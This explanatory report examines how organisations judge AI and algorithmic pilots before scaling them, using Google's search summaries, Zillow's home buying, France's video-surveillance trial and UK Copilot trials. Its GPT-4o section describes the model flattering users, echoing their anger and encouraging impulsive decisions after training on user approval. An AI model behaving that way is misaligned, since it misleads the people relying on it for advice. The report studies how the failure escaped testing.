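But the fault wasn't limited to one question, because the system could treat a joke as advice when it was the only relevant text available. After 25 years of running a search engine, Google knew that the web contains satire and that people on forums make things up. Testers could have collected a few hundred satirical articles and forum jokes, typed in the questions they appear to answer, and read the results. Google doesn't list what its testers tried, so they may have done some of this and missed the worst cases. After the complaints, its engineers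 found patterns in the errors and made more than a dozen changes within a couple of weeks, including limits on satire and user posts. Hindsight made that easier, but the speed suggests that a test aimed at this kind of fault would probably have found it.

Google's published figures don't show how often the summaries were wrong. The company said they were about as accurate as featured snippets, the extracts it already showed above some search results, but it gave no accuracy rate for either. It also said that fewer than one in seven million distinct searches with a summary produced content that broke its rules. That figure covers violations such as harmful or obscene material, and a summary can be wrong without breaking those rules. Google also reported that people were more satisfied with their results, but people who look something up usually don't know the answer, so they can be satisfied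 with a wrong one.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI relied on users' approval in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. After the update, the chatbot flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear "sycophancy". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update got through the company's checks.

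OpenAI checked new versions in four main ways. It ran offline tests, without live users, to measure mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness. It also ran safety tests, mostly for direct harm that a malicious user might cause, but also for answers about subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff held long conversations with the model, which they called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and examined their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how they used the chatbot.

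The offline results were generally good and the trial users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and had people researching related problems. Managers gave the favourable results more weight than a few experts' unease and released the update.

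The user trial was particularly weak evidence because of how OpenAI had trained the update. During training, the company scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of those that score well. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

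OpenAI then used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to judge the trial as well. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, a model trained on their approval will do well in a trial that measures their approval. Adding more users to the trial would only have given OpenAI a more precise measurement of how much people liked the flattery.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began a rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

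OpenAI learned from wide use how people's requests were changing. It said they were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and flattery does more damage in such advice than in help with computer code. But OpenAI could have discovered the flattery without releasing the model to 500 million people. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's own Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy.

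That section would not have been hard to turn into a test. A tester could describe the same poor business plan twice, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's, and compare the verdicts. Running a few hundred such pairs on the old and new versions would probably have revealed the change before any customer saw it. Of the four companies, OpenAI has the least excuse here, because it had already written down the behaviour it did not want and some of its testers were uneasy.

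OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, block a launch. It said it would block a launch for these problems even when user trials look good and the only evidence against the launch is a tester's judgement. That promise matters most, because it would have changed the decision in April. OpenAI also planned an extra early phase for volunteers in some cases, which would help only if the company asked them about more than whether they liked the new version.

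### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow could not easily undo its expansion, because it had bought thousands of houses. The company runs a US property website known for its automatic estimates of home values. In 2018 it also started a business called Zillow Offers, which bought homes for cash, renovated them and resold them. The programme began with small pilots, according to Fortune (2022).

To make money this way, Zillow had to forecast what a home would sell for three to six months later. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors on an earnings call on 2 November (Zillow, 2021) that the company had tested this on historical data and in simulations. Zillow had also set a public limit of 2% on its average gain or loss per home, or about US$8,000 on a $400,000 home. It gained an average of 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose between 5% and 7% in the fourth.

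The profit should have worried Zillow almost as much as the loss, because the company had been wrong about prices by far more than it had planned for, and the error happened to be in its favor. In the third quarter, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021).

On the day of the earnings call, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It also reduced the recorded value of its homes by $304 million, because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to recover. Such write-downs totaled $407.9 million for the year, according to Zillow's *Form 10-K*, the annual report it filed with the US financial regulator. The part of the company that contained Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax in 2021, compared with $320 million in 2020.

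Historical tests can mislead a business like this. According to the same filing, Zillow's website estimates had a median error of 2.65% for homes on the market and 7.26% for other homes. Such errors do little harm if they are unrelated, because a company that overpays for one house will underpay for another. But when the whole market changes, the errors run in the same direction, and the loss grows with the number of houses bought. At Zillow's average selling price for 2021, about $388,000, a 5% shortfall costs less than $2 million on 100 homes and almost $190 million on the 9,680 homes that Zillow bought in one quarter.

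Sellers' choices also skew which homes Zillow buys. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow. Owners are most likely to accept when Zillow has overvalued their homes, since those whose homes it has undervalued can sell elsewhere. A test on past sales includes both kinds of homes, so it makes the forecasts look safer than they are. A pilot with real offers can reveal this if someone compares the homes Zillow bought with those it failed to get.

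Investors who sued Zillow allege that its staff also overrode the forecasts. A court order reprinted in Zillow's *Appendix* (2026) to its Supreme Court petition summarises their account. They say Zillow was falling behind its rivals in late 2020 and early 2021 and launched Project Ketchup to buy homes faster. Purchasing managers allegedly raised the algorithm's price by up to 7%, and purchases more than doubled in a quarter. Zillow allegedly also cut contractors' pay, so that many turned down work and unrenovated houses piled up.

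If this is true, Zillow tested one way of setting prices and expanded with another, and even an excellent algorithm would not have protected it. The courts have allowed the investors to sue as a group but have not decided whether the allegations are true. Zillow asked the Supreme Court in June 2026 to review that ruling, and the request was still pending in August, according to Real Estate News (2026).

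Zillow's problem was harder to foresee than the other companies' problems. A pandemic froze the housing market, then prices rose at an unprecedented rate, and no historical data contained that sequence. But Barton refused to blame bad luck alone, saying it would be naive to assume that nothing similar would happen again. The 2008 financial crisis had also shown that US house prices could move sharply. Zillow could not have predicted the autumn of 2021, but it could have worked out what a 5% error would cost at each size of business. By the end of June, its actual results were also well outside its own limit, and it could have stopped buying homes until it understood why.

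### Commercial pressures

Growth targets can make it hard for a pilot to fail. According to court papers described in Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*, Barton aimed for $20 billion in revenue over five years, with Zillow buying and selling 5,000 homes a month. He also told investors that the business would become consistently profitable only at a large scale. This is true of some businesses, but managers can then blame any loss in a pilot on its small size. A company can guard against this by deciding in advance which results would count against the product at any size. Zillow's 2% limit could have been such a test if the company had also stopped buying when it exceeded the limit in the profitable direction.

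After a rival launches, delay looks expensive because the company can count the customers it loses each week while it tests, but not the accidents that testing prevents. Managers may also take a rival's success as evidence that the idea works. Zillow's rivals had entered the market years earlier, and their experience showed that people would sell their homes online, but not that Zillow's forecasts were good enough for it to buy at the same pace.

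Adding a user costs a software company very little. In the imaginary benefits agency, expanding the assistant from 12 caseworkers to 300 would at least require a training budget, and somebody would have to ask for the pilot's results. OpenAI moved its update from a small trial to general use in two days. When a launch needs no new staff or money, a finance director has no reason to ask for evidence, so the company has to deliberately set a point at which someone does.

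The ease of changing software also helps companies be cautious. They can release a change to 1% of users before the rest, and can often restore the old version quickly. By contrast, after Zillow decided to close Zillow Offers, its home-buying business, it still had to complete purchases it had signed contracts for, and it expected the closure to continue into the second half of 2022.

Frequent updates also make people less cautious. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. It expected the April change to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce it in advance, though it later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Its release notes also gave too little detail about what had changed. A business that relied on ChatGPT therefore had no particular reason to test again that week.

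Customers often assume that the seller has done the testing. Epic's model came as part of record software that hospitals already used, and Epic had hundreds of other customers, so a hospital could easily assume that one of them had checked the model carefully. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients. Epic had tested its model at three sites and could reasonably expect each hospital to check the results on its own wards. But if a hospital expects Epic to have done that, nobody tests the model on that hospital's patients.

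More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of Epic's model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results. Some may have had good reasons, since the second version has to be trained on local records and takes work to install. A hospital that had counted its own alerts and missed cases would know how urgently it needed to switch.

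## Reading what the pilot showed

People deciding whether to expand a pilot usually see only a summary of it, often written by the team that ran it. Every figure in the summary may be correct and still fall well short of justifying the expansion. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings, for example, were an accurate record, but only of what users liked. An auditor has to check the records behind the summary, and six questions cover most of what can go wrong.

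| Question | Records to ask for |
|---|---|
| Who took part, and who chose them? | A list of sites, staff and cases, including those left out |
| What was the comparison? | Results for similar work done without the system |
| Did anyone count missed cases? | A check of cases in which the system raised no alert |
| Did someone measure the results, or did users report them? | Raw logs, survey questions and the definition of each category |
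| What counted as success, and when did the organisation decide this? | A dated plan with a pass mark |
| Which version ran? | Version numbers, settings and a log of changes |

The missed cases are likely to be the hardest to find, because software can log only the events it detects.

France's trial of algorithmic video surveillance is a good case to practise on, because the law that authorised it also required an evaluation, and the evaluators published unflattering figures. The law was enacted on 19 May 2023, the year before the Paris Olympics, and allowed software to analyse live camera images at large sporting, recreational and cultural events until 31 March 2025. The software could look for eight things: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, intrusions into closed areas, people who had fallen, sudden crowd movements, dangerously dense crowds, and fires.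 The law banned facial recognition in the trial and did not allow an alert alone to justify a decision about a person.

The pilot's four participants were the Paris police, the national railway operator SNCF, the Paris metro operator RATP and the city of Cannes. Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) told the Senate in *Rapport d'information* that the pilot involved 47 deployments at about 30 events, used roughly 800 cameras and cost about €0.9 million. The official evaluation is the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The committee's independent members, who included parliamentarians, a judge, academics and engineers, sat alongside representatives of the organisations using the software.

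### Sites, staff and comparison

Cannes was the only city that chose to join, and all eleven SNCF staff who worked on the trial were volunteers. The railway left out stations near the Stade de France, where it already had many security staff, and stations where nobody could have reached an incident in time. These decisions were sensible, but they mean that the SNCF's results come from stations where the software had a reasonable chance of being useful, so the results can't simply be multiplied by the number of stations in France.

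The Olympics, by contrast, made the software look less useful. Paris was full of police, soldiers, private guards and volunteers, who noticed most problems without its help. At the Yves-du-Manoir stadium, the police pointed one camera at a side entrance that officers were already guarding. The Comité d'évaluation concluded that the software was less useful during the Games than at ordinary events, although Parliament had justified the trial by the special dangers of the Games. An auditor should note whether each of these selections made the results look better or worse, because one pilot can contain both kinds of bias.

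Working out what the software added is harder still, because it requires knowing what staff would have noticed without it. An organisation can find out by comparing similar stations with and without the alerts, or by hiding the alerts from staff some of the time and seeing what they report anyway. The French evaluators had to rely on judgement, so they listed the incidents that had required someone to step in and that, in their view, nobody would have detected without the software. The police had one, an intrusion at the rowing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne. The SNCF had seven, three during the Olympics, one during the Paralympics and three in earlier tests. The committee called the number extremely low for the money and equipment involved.

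A list like this can overstate or understate the software's contribution. A guard might have seen one of the intruders a minute later anyway, in which case the software contributed less than the list suggests. The list also leaves out cases in which an operator looked at an alert, decided nothing was wrong and kept a patrol free for something else. The committee thought such checks had some value but had no way to quantify it.

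### What the alerts were worth

The metro and railway figures for the Olympics show how much the choice of measure matters. The last two columns give percentages of all alerts.

| | Alerts | Correct | False | Useful | Precision | Useful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, intrusions | 1,546 | 1,222 | 324 | 11 | 79% | 0.7% |
| RATP, dense crowds | 346 | 305 | 41 | 1 | 88% | 0.3% |
| RATP, abandoned objects | 193 | 42 | 151 | 2 | 22% | 1.0% |
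| SNCF, abandoned objects | 270 | 102 | 168 | 21 | 38% | 7.8% |

The metro's intrusion alerts were 79% precise, but more than 99% of them were useless, so supporters and opponents could each cite an accurate figure. When an authorized maintenance worker on the tracks sets off an alert, the software has worked as designed, but the operator has still wasted a minute. The committee therefore distinguished technical false positives, where the software misidentified what was in the image, from operational ones, where it was correct but nobody needed to know.

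The useful alerts in the three metro rows add up to 14, the same number that the RATP passed to its security control room during the Games, so "useful" seems to mean that an operator thought the alert worth passing on. According to the committee, operators passed on so few because so many staff were already in the stations. The share of useful alerts might be higher in a quiet station on an ordinary night, so an auditor should not treat either 0.7% or 79% as a fixed property of the software.

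The number of alerts also depends on how soon the software can repeat one, which the RATP set at 30 seconds for the same camera, zone and type of event. A cleaner who spends ten minutes in a closed area could therefore generate about twenty correct alerts. The 1,222 correct alerts may represent far fewer people, so an auditor who wants to know how often anyone entered a closed area should ask for the number of incidents rather than the number of alerts.

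The SNCF defined usefulness differently, counting an abandoned object as relevant if its contents were hidden, as with a suitcase, or if it was dangerous in itself, as with a gas bottle. Of the 102 objects that the software identified correctly, 81 were maintenance items such as buckets and brooms, which left 21 relevant ones. Most of the 168 false alerts came from station furniture, puddles, reflections and changes in the light. The software also mistook people who were sitting still, including homeless people, for abandoned objects. None of the 21 relevant alerts led to an intervention during the Olympics, when all three of the SNCF's interventions were for intrusions. Because the SNCF counted objects that merited a check, while the RATP apparently counted only alerts that merited a call, the table doesn't show that the SNCF's version was eight times as useful as the metro's.

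A summary can overstate what the record shows. In its contribution to the evaluation, the RATP wrote that the software had led directly to 62 operational interventions over the whole trial. The committee describes the same 62 as cases that operators sent to the control room for a further check, only a few of which led to anyone going to the scene.

An auditor should also redo the sums. The SNCF reported that more than 80% of its 989 Olympic alerts were correct. But across all six events for which the SNCF gave totals, the software raised 893 intrusion alerts, of which 233 were false. If the Olympics were one of the six, they accounted for 714 of those alerts and the other events for 179. Even if all 179 were false, at least 54 false intrusion alerts would have come from the Games. Adding the 168 false alerts about objects would give at least 222 errors in 989 alerts, so at most 78% would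 have been correct. A change in counting rules may explain this small difference, but the SNCF should be able to say which rule changed.

At the Cannes film festival in May 2024, the city's software raised 37,194 alarms. Police officers reviewed 25,639 of them, and none required an officer on the ground. If the software ran for all twelve days of the festival, it raised an average of about two alarms a minute, day and night, with a single officer on each shift to review them. Officers didn't examine nearly a third of the alarms, so they could have missed a real emergency that the software had detected. The software classified an outstretched arm and someone scratching their nose as guns, and it once classified the pavement as a person who had fallen over.

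The organisations that used the software also supplied most of the figures. The committee visited control rooms and questioned operators, but it could not count every alert itself. The Paris police collected no statistics during the Olympics, saying officers were not yet familiar enough with the software. During the Paralympics they recorded 431 detections, of which 45 were false and 55 were useful enough for the command room to act on. These figures are better than those from the metro, but they were recorded after the police had gained experience, and there are no earlier police figures for comparison.

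Staff opinion was more favourable than the counts. Five of the SNCF's six video operators wanted the trials to continue, and metro staff were enthusiastic, but a police operator told the committee that AI was perhaps the future, but not the present. One SNCF operator was not bothered by the number of false alerts, because their cause was always clear. Such answers are good evidence on whether people will put up with a tool, but not on whether it catches intruders, because operators do not know about the ones it misses.

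### Why nobody knows what the cameras missed

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, so it doesn't count the people the software misses. If 100 people walk onto the tracks and the software raises 50 alerts, of which 40 are correct, its precision is 80%, but it has missed 60 people. High precision can even be a warning sign, because the easiest way to avoid false alerts is to raise very few alerts.

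The French operators deliberately set high thresholds for alerts to avoid overwhelming their staff. Many set the crowd-density alert to go off only when there were more than ten people at over five per square metre. The RATP set the speed threshold for sudden crowd movements so high that it had no such alerts during the Olympics. The SNCF reported 100% precision for dense crowds, based on five alerts. Without knowing how many dense crowds there were, nobody can say whether the software worked well or missed most of them.

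To count missed events properly, people would have had to watch all the video and compare what they saw with the alerts. The organisations rarely had the staff for that, since the software was meant to monitor more screens than people could watch. The committee repeatedly suggested checking a sample instead, but only some users did so, and only occasionally. The police blamed a lack of time and resources. The committee accepted that explanation for crowd movements, which are hard to define and reproduce, but was less willing to accept it for simpler events such as intrusions.

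Sampling would have taken little work for common events. An organisation can pick a few hundred short video clips at random, ask someone who cannot see the alerts to list the events in them, and compare that list with the alerts. This doesn't work for rare events, because hundreds of clips may not contain a single intruder. The committee therefore wanted staff to stage events, such as leaving a bag on a platform or walking into a closed area. If staff stage 50 intrusions in different places and lighting and the software detects 45, the organisation has learned more about missed intrusions than it would from a month of correct alerts.

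The committee saw how easy a check could be when it visited Vaires-sur-Marne. The software had detected two police patrols inside the closed zone, but nobody had asked whether it had missed any others. At the committee's request, the police checked and found that only those two had been there. Two patrols are too small a sample to prove much.

The SNCF searched its incident reports for events that the software should have detected and found none on the cameras and dates in question. That is better than no check, but a report exists only if somebody noticed the incident. The search also found serious crowd problems at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, but none of the cameras that the SNCF had set up to detect dense crowds could see the affected area. An auditor should count both crowds outside the cameras' view and crowds the software fails to recognise, because both are missed events for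 passengers.

### Success criteria and versions

The Comité d'évaluation settled its evaluation protocol on 25 July 2024, the day before the opening ceremony. By then, the police had run their first tests at a Depeche Mode concert on 3 March, and the Cannes festival had been over for two months. The government had written the technical requirements and chosen the suppliers before the committee started work. The committee can't be blamed for the late protocol, since it had to wait until June for its last members, but the delay meant each organisation had to invent its own measures.

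The protocol listed indicators such as false alerts, interventions following an alert and the public's view of the trial. A success criterion also needs a threshold, fixed in advance, and the organisation must stop if the system fails to meet it. For example, the system might have to detect at least 90% of staged intrusions with no more than five useless alerts per operator per hour. The committee considered the decision to abandon the system, extend it or make it permanent to be political and outside its remit. That was a proper limit on its role, but somebody should have said before the Games which results would lead to which choice.

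Before the trial started, members of Parliament were already proposing to make algorithmic surveillance generally available. In September 2024, four months before the committee's report, Laurent Nuñez told the National Assembly that he was strongly in favour of renewal. As prefect of police, he headed one of the four user organisations, and he also sat on the committee.

The trial tested two products, one from Wintics, used by the police, the SNCF and the RATP, and one from Videtics, used by Cannes. Neither learned from the images it processed. The suppliers improved their algorithms after the early tests, but only some of the changes reached the version that ran during the Olympics. The same version could perform very differently from one camera to the next. It did better with cameras close to their subjects and in enclosed spaces such as corridors, and worse at night. Technicians had set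 up some cameras in fine weather, and users had to turn several of them off when heavy rain came at the start of the Games. An auditor should therefore treat the software, the camera, the zone drawn on the image and the alert threshold together as the version that ran.

### The uses that worked, and Cannes at Christmas

The software worked best at detecting people who entered closed areas or went the wrong way. It was most useful where an area had too few staff to watch it but enough nearby to respond. The Vaires-sur-Marne venue, for example, bordered a large uninhabited island. Police on bicycles could get there quickly, and drones could check an alert first. At the Gare du Nord, the software alerted an operator to a person on the Eurostar tracks who had gone under a locomotive, and police later caught the person further along. Preventing one accident on the tracks could save a life and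 hours of delays, so a handful of useful alerts may justify a system if the useless ones cause little trouble.

The software also counted dense crowds reasonably well, but staff were usually already present where crowds formed. The SNCF has to set up security cordons for about 14,000 abandoned objects a year, so a reliable detector would be valuable, but the software was not reliable enough. It failed outright at detecting fires and fallen people, and it mistook illuminated signs, vehicle lights and sunlit fountains for fires.

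Cannes tried again later in the year, at the NRJ Music Awards, a marathon and the Christmas market, and got better results. City staff chose fixed cameras that were not mounted too high. Videtics adjusted the settings and provided an on-call engineer, and the officers got more time to prepare and a better workstation. The software, which had missed some police officers' guns at the festival, detected the rifles of soldiers patrolling the Christmas market. It also detected a blunt katana that someone had won at the funfair, the only alert at any of the Cannes events that officers went to check.

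Much of the evidence for this improvement comes from a committee member's visit on 11 December and from what officers told her. They had fewer false alarms to deal with and were no longer discouraged, as they had been after the festival. However, Cannes had also raised the threshold for an alarm, which reduces false alarms but may make the software miss more events. The public events being monitored were also different. During the marathon, the software had the permitted direction of travel reversed, and Videtics could not fix the fault before the race ended. An auditor could reasonably accept that the system had become bearable for the officers, but still ask for the same counts as at the festival and a test of missed events at the new threshold.

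The later results are a good argument against judging a system by its first week. They are also a reason to record every change, because the improvement came mostly from people preparing and adjusting the system. If Cannes expanded to a hundred events a year, Videtics and the city might not be able to prepare for each one as carefully as they did for the Christmas market.

### Extending an inconclusive trial

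The committee said the trial could not support any general conclusion about AI in video surveillance, because it covered few products and a very unusual event. In February 2025, Dumont and de La Gontrie also found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and recommended extending the trial with changes.

Parliament first tried to extend the trial through a law on transport security. The trial's legal authority ran out on 31 March 2025, and on 24 April the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, struck out the extension because it had no link with the original bill, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) explained in a later submission to the Council. The ruling was procedural and did not settle whether the surveillance worked.

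The government then included a two-year extension of the trial in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. *Amendement N° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025) would have deleted the extension, but it failed, and the trial's end date moved to 31 December 2027.

Before that date, the government introduced a 2026 public order bill, known as RIPOST, to extend the trial until the end of 2030 and allow it in more places. The new interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, sponsored the bill. In committee, members of the National Assembly removed the extension by adopting *Amendement n°CL318*, in which Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues said the evaluations had shown the system to be ineffective. The government responded with an amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, to restore the extension.

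Parliament adopted the bill in July 2026, and the Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The extension remained in the law as article 50. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) explains that the police may now use the software until 2030, and no longer only for events such as concerts and matches. They can also use it around buildings and public places where the risk of terrorism or serious violence is particularly high, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. Authorisations can last three months and be renewed for as long as the threat continues. A ministerial order will list the buildings, but the list was still unknown in September 2026.

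There is a respectable case for extending a trial like this one. The evaluation lasted about nine months, and much of that time was spent learning to use the software. Outside the Games, most events lasted two or three days, which left little time to adjust the cameras. In a committee debate on the 2030 Games bill, recorded by the Assemblée nationale, one member cited the video trial as an example of something that had not had enough time. Cannes showed that a second attempt could go better. Ending the trial would also have stopped a promising use, detecting intruders on railway tracks, because of failures in other uses. An extension at least keeps an end date, unlike a permanent law.

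On the other hand, an organisation can always say it needs more time, and it has little reason to run a decisive test if an unclear result brings a renewal. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues, who wanted to keep the 2027 date, argued that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the system was effective. This was fairer than claiming that evaluators had shown it to be ineffective, since they had found some uses satisfactory. La Quadrature du Net calls the process a strategy of small steps, in which each renewal makes the cameras more familiar and prevents a real debate about whether to have them. The evaluation committee found no breach of civil liberties in the trial, but it also warned that people could get used to the technology as a means of surveillance. If the software runs to the new end date, the experiment will have spanned more than seven years, although Parliament approved it for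 less than two.

The better argument for an extension depends on how the extra time is used. Longer authorisations solve a problem the evaluators identified, by giving technicians weeks instead of days to adjust a camera. A useful extension would also have concentrated on detecting intrusions, left out fires and fallen people until a supplier had something better to offer, and required tests using staged events, with a pass mark. The 2026 law instead added new kinds of places while the basic question was still open. Results from concerts and stations may not apply to a government building or a place of worship. In September, La Quadrature du Net was still asking which companies would supply the software and whether the evaluation committee would return. If the supplier is new, even the intrusion results from Paris would be evidence about a different product.

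### Minutes saved and calls counted

France at least recorded its false alerts, whereas many office pilots record mainly what people think of the tool. In the last three months of 2024, the UK government gave about 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. The Government Digital Service, which ran the trial, announced in 2025 that users had saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or nearly two weeks a year.

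The civil servants estimated those minutes themselves, which meant guessing how long each task would have taken without the assistant. Someone who enjoys using it may guess too high. People may also forget to subtract the time they spent correcting a draft, and they can't subtract the time a colleague spent on an error they didn't notice. A finance director who multiplied 26 minutes by the size of the civil service would be basing a savings forecast on self-reported estimates.

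The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own use of Copilot over the same months, with 1,000 licences, most of which went to volunteers. Its staff also liked the assistant and reported saving time. But the department went further and compared users with non-users on set tasks. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better, although the time saved on emails was tiny. They made slides faster but to a lower standard, and they were slower and less accurate at spreadsheet analysis. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive.

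The two evaluations are compatible, because people can save time on an email and then spend it on something nobody measures or lose it on a spreadsheet. Set tasks have their own weakness, because in ordinary work people can avoid using the assistant for jobs it does badly. The cross-government figure is decent evidence that staff would welcome Copilot, and the department's tests are better evidence on which tasks they should use it for, but neither would justify cutting posts.

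Nebraska expanded an AI assistant statewide after a pilot that it reported in terms of referrals and call volume. Those figures are useful for showing that people used the service, but they do not measure accuracy. A referral to the wrong office counts as much as one to the right office, and a drop in calls can mean that people got their answer or that they gave up. An auditor could measure accuracy by taking a random sample of conversations and asking an experienced caseworker to write down the correct answer to each question without seeing the assistant's. Comparing the two sets of answers would give an error rate and identify callers whom the assistant should have referred to someone but did not.

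## Working out what growth changes

Pilot results describe a small deployment, even when they are honest and complete. Before applying them to a larger one, an organisation has to work out which numbers will change. It can estimate most of the changes with simple arithmetic and a few weeks of extra checking. A rough estimate is often enough, for example, to see that the reviewers will run out of time.

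### Rarer problems and false alerts

The effect of a different base rate is the easiest to calculate. The calculation needs the system's sensitivity, which is the share of real problems it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of problem-free cases it leaves alone. Suppose an organisation pilots a system with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on high-risk cases, of which 10% have the problem. It then uses the system on everyone, and only 1% have the problem. For every 10,000 cases, the results are:

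| | Pilot, 10% base rate | Expansion, 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with the problem | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 900 | 90 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 10 |
| False alerts | 450 | 495 |
| All alerts | 1,350 | 585 |
| Precision | 67% | 15% |

The number of false alerts barely changes, because most cases are problem-free in both columns, but there are only a tenth as many problems to find. Staff found a problem behind two in three alerts during the pilot, and now find one behind fewer than one in six. To restore the pilot's precision without missing more problems, the supplier would have to cut the share of problem-free cases that the system flags from 5% to less than 0.5%.

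A forecast can easily leave this effect out. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI checks on US food benefits, assumes that 80% of flags are correct and does not test other values. In a state with few payment errors, a smaller share of the same software's flags would probably be correct.

To estimate the new base rate, an organisation can draw a few hundred cases at random from the places due to join and have an experienced person check them without the system. In the imaginary benefits agency, the Northfield pilot's warnings had 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If only 2% of claims in the next office had mismatched incomes, instead of 10%, precision would fall from 64% to about 25%. A sample of 400 claims would contain about eight mismatches at the lower rate and 40 at the higher one, a difference easily large enough to tell the two rates apart.

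Sensitivity and specificity can change as well. Epic's sepsis model, for instance, needed very different thresholds in different hospitals to catch the same share of cases. The agency should therefore also run the assistant silently on the sampled claims.

### People the pilot barely included

An average can hide a serious failure in a small group. Suppose the agency runs a broader pilot of 1,000 claims, of which ten come from self-employed people. The assistant gets four of those ten drafts wrong, and 36 of the other 990. The overall error rate is 4%, and nobody is likely to notice that four of the 40 wrong drafts are for self-employed people. But if self-employed people make 15% of claims nationally, the overall rate will rise to about 9%, and two-thirds of the wrong drafts will be theirs.

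A smaller group may not appear in the pilot. If one claim in 1,000 comes from people with a particular kind of pension, a random pilot of 1,000 claims has a 37% chance of including none of their claims. A national service that handles 300,000 claims a year would receive about 300 from this group.

The agency can find such failures faster by testing old cases than by making the pilot somewhat larger. It can ask front-line staff which cases are unusual, collect old files of each kind whose correct outcome is known, and run them through the system without affecting anyone. It should report separate error rates for each group and for unusual inputs, such as photographed documents or letters in other languages.

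The staff who use the system change too. People who expect a tool to help them are more likely to volunteer for its pilot, so the pilot tends to overstate the average benefit. List (2026), in *Two Selection Problems, One Bias Term*, gives a formula for the overstatement as a share of the true average effect:

ρ × (σ/β) × λ

Here ρ is the correlation between how much people gain and how ready they are to sign up, σ is the standard deviation of the gains, and β is the average gain. λ depends only on the sign-up rate and grows as fewer people volunteer. It is 0.80 if half of those invited sign up, 1.75 if one in ten do, and 2.42 if one in fifty do. With a modest correlation of 0.3 and a standard deviation equal to the average gain, a true average gain of 10% would appear as 12.4%, 15.3% or 17.3% at those three sign-up rates.

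Suppose Northfield's twelve volunteers were one in ten of the caseworkers invited, and they saved 15 minutes a file. On List's assumptions, the agency should expect the average caseworker to save about 10 minutes. With data from volunteers alone, nobody can measure the correlation between gains and willingness to sign up, so it is sensible to try several values. Correlations from 0.1 to 0.5 give average savings of about 13 down to 8 minutes. The formula also assumes that gains and willingness follow a bell curve, so it is better for testing a budget than for correcting a result. If the expanded tool will also be optional, on similar terms, no correction is needed, because volunteers are the right people to study.

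Sign-up rates can be very low. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, an evaluation of AI-drafted replies to patients, recruited 16 doctors through a mailing list of 1,189 addresses. Doctors who rated the same message agreed very little about its quality, so a different 16 might have reached a different conclusion.

### Less time to check, and more trust

Suppose ten reviewers handle 200 alerts a day during a pilot. In an eight-hour day, each reviewer gets 20 alerts and has 24 minutes for each one. After expansion, the system produces 10,000 alerts a day, and the organisation quadruples the team to 40. Each reviewer now gets 250 alerts a day and has less than two minutes for each one.

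*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, requires that the number of outputs, multiplied by the time a proper review takes, not exceed the reviewers' available time. If a proper review takes ten minutes, 10,000 alerts a day require 209 reviewers working eight hours without a break. An organisation with forty reviewers can properly handle only 1,920 alerts a day, so it has to hire more people, raise the alert threshold, or expand to fewer places.

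An overloaded team usually reviews each alert faster rather than leaving 8,000 untouched. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where a promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets for each application. After promotion, examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

Review can be rushed even before AI is introduced. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements before a judge rules against someone who has not responded to a debt claim. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 of these judgments and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. The law students who did the audit spent an average of 14 minutes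 on each case.

Time pressure also changes how people use AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, participants relied more on the AI when they were rushed, and wrong advice then did more damage. But the evidence is mixed, because AI help also seemed to make up for some of the accuracy people lost by rushing.

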